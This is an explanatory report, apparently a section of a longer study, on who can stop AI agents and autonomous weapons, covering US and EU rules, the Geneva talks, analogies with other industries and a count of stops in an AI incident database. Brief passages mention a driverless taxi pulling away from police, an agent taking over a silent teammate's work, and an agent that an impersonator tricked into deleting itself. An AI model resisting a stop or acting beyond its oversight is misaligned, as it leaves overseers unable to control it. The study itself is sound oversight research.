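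## What the rules require and how often systems are stopped

Cutting off a group of agents takes someone with both the ability and the authority to do it. Laws and policies could specify who that is, but most require less. The US military's policy on autonomous weapons requires commanders to keep some judgment over the use of force, and the European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep a way of interrupting certain systems. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have so far agreed only to keep drafting rules.

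### Human judgment in US weapons policy

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

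Neither version explains which levels are appropriate, as the Arms Control Association points out. In a 2018 paper, the US government said that the right level differs between weapons, between operations and even between functions of the same weapon. It also said that judgment is distinct from manual control, so an officer can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot. On this reading, even a Patriot battery in automatic mode could comply.

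The directive's narrower requirements are stricter. Testers must establish that a weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or request an operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's displays. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. The directive covers only weapons, so it probably does not apply to software that only recommends targets, like the programs reportedly used in Gaza.

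On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would put parts of the policy into law, but the bill does not specify what human judgment involves either.

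The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new text describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing the present. But the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could describe either arrangement, so it would not stop the military from switching from the first to the second.

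### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build in this ability. The deployer, the organisation using the system, must make sure someone oversees it. A separate article requires the deployer to suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses certain risks.

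These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Article 14 is easier to enforce than the directive's standard, because an inspector can press the stop button and see whether the system halts. Perez objects that the Act does not specify who may order a halt, what evidence justifies one, or who is responsible if it comes too late. Knight Capital could disconnect its trading system in 2012 but had no clear guidance on when to do so. A stop button would not have helped OpenAI's staff during the attack on Hugging Face, because they did not know there was anything to stop.

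If a system causes harm, a rule requiring human oversight can also shift blame to an overseer who had little chance of preventing it. Perez cites Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that they make algorithms look legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot perform.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2026, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave a group of government experts two more years to work on an instrument covering lethal autonomous weapons. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*,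 the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 states favour binding rules. Before the conference, seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. It argues that people cannot reliably predict or limit what these weapons will do, which makes it hard to protect civilians. The UN human rights office also fears that armed groups and criminals will get hold of them.

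The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules. The main argument against them is that existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons and is adequate. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, the US delegation said a non-binding text could clarify what the law requires, while Russia was unwilling to commit itself in advance, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported.

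Commanders must already distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, as the opponents say. But Anews notes that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. Without knowing the place, she cannot properly weigh the harm to civilians there. Limits on the time and area of an attack would reduce this problem, and the US directive already requires US weapons to stay within such limits. The United States may therefore object less to the content of a possible treaty than to losing the freedom to change its own rules. One official can waive the directive's review and a president can order a rewrite in 90 days, but a treaty would be much harder to alter.

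The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Supporters could turn to the UN General Assembly, where, in a committee vote in October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations. A treaty made there would not bind states that refused to join. The table compares what the three sets of rules require.

| Rules | What someone must keep | Who must keep it | Legal force |
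|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate human judgment over force | US weapon designers, commanders and operators | Internal policy, which officials can change |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | A means of interrupting a high-risk system | The provider builds it and the deployer oversees its use | Binding law that applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Geneva instrument | Undecided | Undecided | Experts to recommend a legal form in 2028 |

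### Who may stop an escalator, a plant, a train or an agent

Older technologies have more detailed rules about stopping. Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop and compares these technologies by what can be stopped, who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts.

| Kind of stop | Who may order it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anyone present | People fail to press the button, or press it without cause |
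| Process plant | Qualified operators, or a regulator or court | An abrupt halt can cause an explosion or a leak |
| Railway | Passengers can raise an alarm, which drivers and controllers assess | Halting one train affects the others |
| Distributed agents | Developer, user organisation and infrastructure company, each for its own part | Nobody can stop the whole system |

Even an escalator's stop button works only if somebody thinks to press it. In February 2026, a man fell and got caught at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. This single comparison is weak evidence that the campaign helped, but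 such reminders cost very little.

At a chemical plant, the person who sees the danger may not be the one who can safely shut the process down. After a refinery fire in 2012, California gave any refinery employee the right to recommend a shutdown and gave the qualified operator in charge the right to order one. Railways divide the decision in a similar way. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where people can get off safely.

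This arrangement depends on telling passengers that somebody has heard them. At Holland Park in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but they saw no response and had no way of knowing that it had worked. About 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

The power to stop an AI agent is split between companies. A developer can withdraw its model, the organisation using the agent can cancel the agent's account, and a cloud company can cut off the computers it runs on. These steps may not stop tasks the agent has already scheduled or passed to others. A model can act only through ordinary software that carries out its requests, so Perez recommends stopping the agent at that software, by revoking its passwords or cutting its connections. This works whatever the model's output, but somebody must still know which passwords and connections the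 agent has.

### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI, which listed 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his categories and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classify the other 1,400 independently. After he excluded cases where AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

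Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases (80%). In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, regulators ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34. Automatic cutoffs inside the systems made the remaining 32.

The models then classified each unstopped case by whether a stop would have been feasible. In 340 cases, somebody could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but did not exist, and the models recorded whether the missing element was technology or legal or institutional authority. Authority was missing in the case of COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Courts could easily have stopped using it, but no institution existed to review, suspend or withdraw it. The missing element was technology in a fatal 2016 crash, when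 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky.

| Harm or system | Cases where a stop was absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal harm | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational harm | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| Non-agentic system | 538 | 87% | 13% |
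| System assisting a human decision | 59 | 58% | 42% |
| Agentic system | 35 | 14% | 86% |

A new law could have made an existing stop usable for most of these harms. But engineers would usually have had to invent or build something before they could stop physical harms or agentic systems, so a legal duty to stop them would have achieved little alone.

The last row is weak evidence about language-model agents because only six of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technology involved software agents. Another 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. The study found only two examples of resistance to a stop among all 1,213 incidents, one of them a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer.

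More autonomous systems were stopped more often, from 18% of cases with non-agentic systems to 32% with agentic ones. Perez does not know whether this is because people are more cautious about autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Part of the reason may be that some places require driverless cars to have permits, which regulators can suspend.

### Missing incidents and machine coding

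The 80% figure describes only reported incidents. A quick stop may prevent the harm that would have led somebody to report the case. Suppose 1,000 systems malfunction and people stop half of them in time. If the database records 80% of the unstopped cases but only 20% of the stopped ones, it will contain 400 unstopped cases and 100 stopped ones. Unstopped cases will then make up 80% of the database, even though people stopped half of the systems.

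How often systems are stopped also depends on what counts as a stop. Uber suspended its self-driving tests after the fatal crash in Tempe, and Perez counts this as a stop. A shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child, but he does not count this because the harm was already complete. The pedestrian in Tempe was also already dead when Uber acted, so the distinction is hard to follow. The models classified none of the 1,213 cases as impossible to stop even in principle, but they counted a stop as possible even if it required technology that did not yet exist.

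The two models agreed on what had stopped a system, if anything, in about 80% of cases, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Given how often they used each category, they would have agreed by chance in roughly 63% and 41% of cases. The count of stops is therefore more reliable than the findings about what was missing. Perez settled disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance, and decided those involving agentic systems or physical harm himself. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. Agreement between two models is better evidence than one model's answer, but they may have learned from similar text and so may make the same mistakes.

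The split between legal and technical gaps also depends heavily on how the study classifies deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms. It counts these cases as legal gaps, on the grounds that victims mainly lacked a legal remedy. Another researcher could call many of them technical, because such content cannot be reliably screened before publication. The result for physical harms and agentic systems depends less on this choice, but it is based on far fewer cases.

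### Reaching every system

Suppose an operator sends a stop command to 100 systems, and each independently has a 99% chance of receiving it. If every system that receives the command obeys it, the chance that all 100 stop is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of reaching all 100, the operator would need links that each work 99.99% of the time. Two independent channels to each system, each 99% reliable, would be enough, because both would fail only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time.

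| Arrangement | Chance of reaching all 100 | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate link to each system, each 99% reliable | 37% | 1 |
| One shared link, 99% reliable | 99% | 1 |
| Two independent channels to each system | 99% | 0.01 |

Failures are not independent when systems share a component, as in the second row. The average number of systems missed is the same as in the first row, but one time in a hundred the command reaches none of them, and otherwise it reaches them all. That might suit an operator of office agents, where a single agent left running could restart the others. A commander of armed drones might prefer separate links, since one drone out of contact is less dangerous than a hundred. A backup channel that runs through the same network as the main one adds little protection, because a network failure disables both.

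A system that misses the stop command can also take over the work of those that stopped, as one OpenAI agent did when a teammate went silent. If agents can create further agents, the operator may not have a complete list of what to stop, and even a perfectly reliable link to every listed system would miss the rest. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a stop at each place where someone can halt an agentic system, and emergency powers for public authorities over infrastructure such as cloud computing. Cutting off a data centre would reach unlisted agents, but it could also take a hospital's records offline.

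### When a stop does harm

The more a stop costs, the surer someone should be that the alarm is genuine before ordering it. Suppose stopping would prevent $1 million of damage if the alarm is genuine. If stopping costs $10,000, it is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being genuine. If an abrupt halt would itself cause $500,000 of damage, that chance must exceed 50%. It is therefore sensible to let anyone stop an escalator but only trained operators shut down a plant.

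A machine can also be more dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013, firefighters put out a fire in the engine of an oil train parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Following railway instructions, they left the engine shut down. No other engine was running to supply the air brakes, and too few hand brakes were on to hold the train. It rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. A drone that loses power in the air or an agent halted halfway through moving a database poses the same kind of problem. The designer of a stop must therefore also decide what state it leaves the system in.

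An order to stop a system can affect more users than intended. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models because of a method for bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known. The government published no specific finding, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order was justified.

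Making a stop easy to order is dangerous unless the system can check who is ordering it, because people can impersonate those allowed to order it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had copied its owner's display name.

### Who may restart a system

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the order in November 2020 but required specified corrections, including a software change, to each aircraft before it flew again. The agency asked for evidence that the danger was gone and did not let the manufacturer decide that for itself. It set no date for the return and did not require the accident investigations to finish first.

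Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. In the United States, he found no AI-specific instrument that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The order against Anthropic's models relied on export controls instead. The company restored worldwide access on 1 July after training a filter to block the bypass.

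Without a rule for restarting, a stop can last too long or end too soon. The Air Force took the decision to fire Patriot missiles from the crews and still held it 14 years later. OpenAI resumed its tests four days before the attack on Hugging Face.
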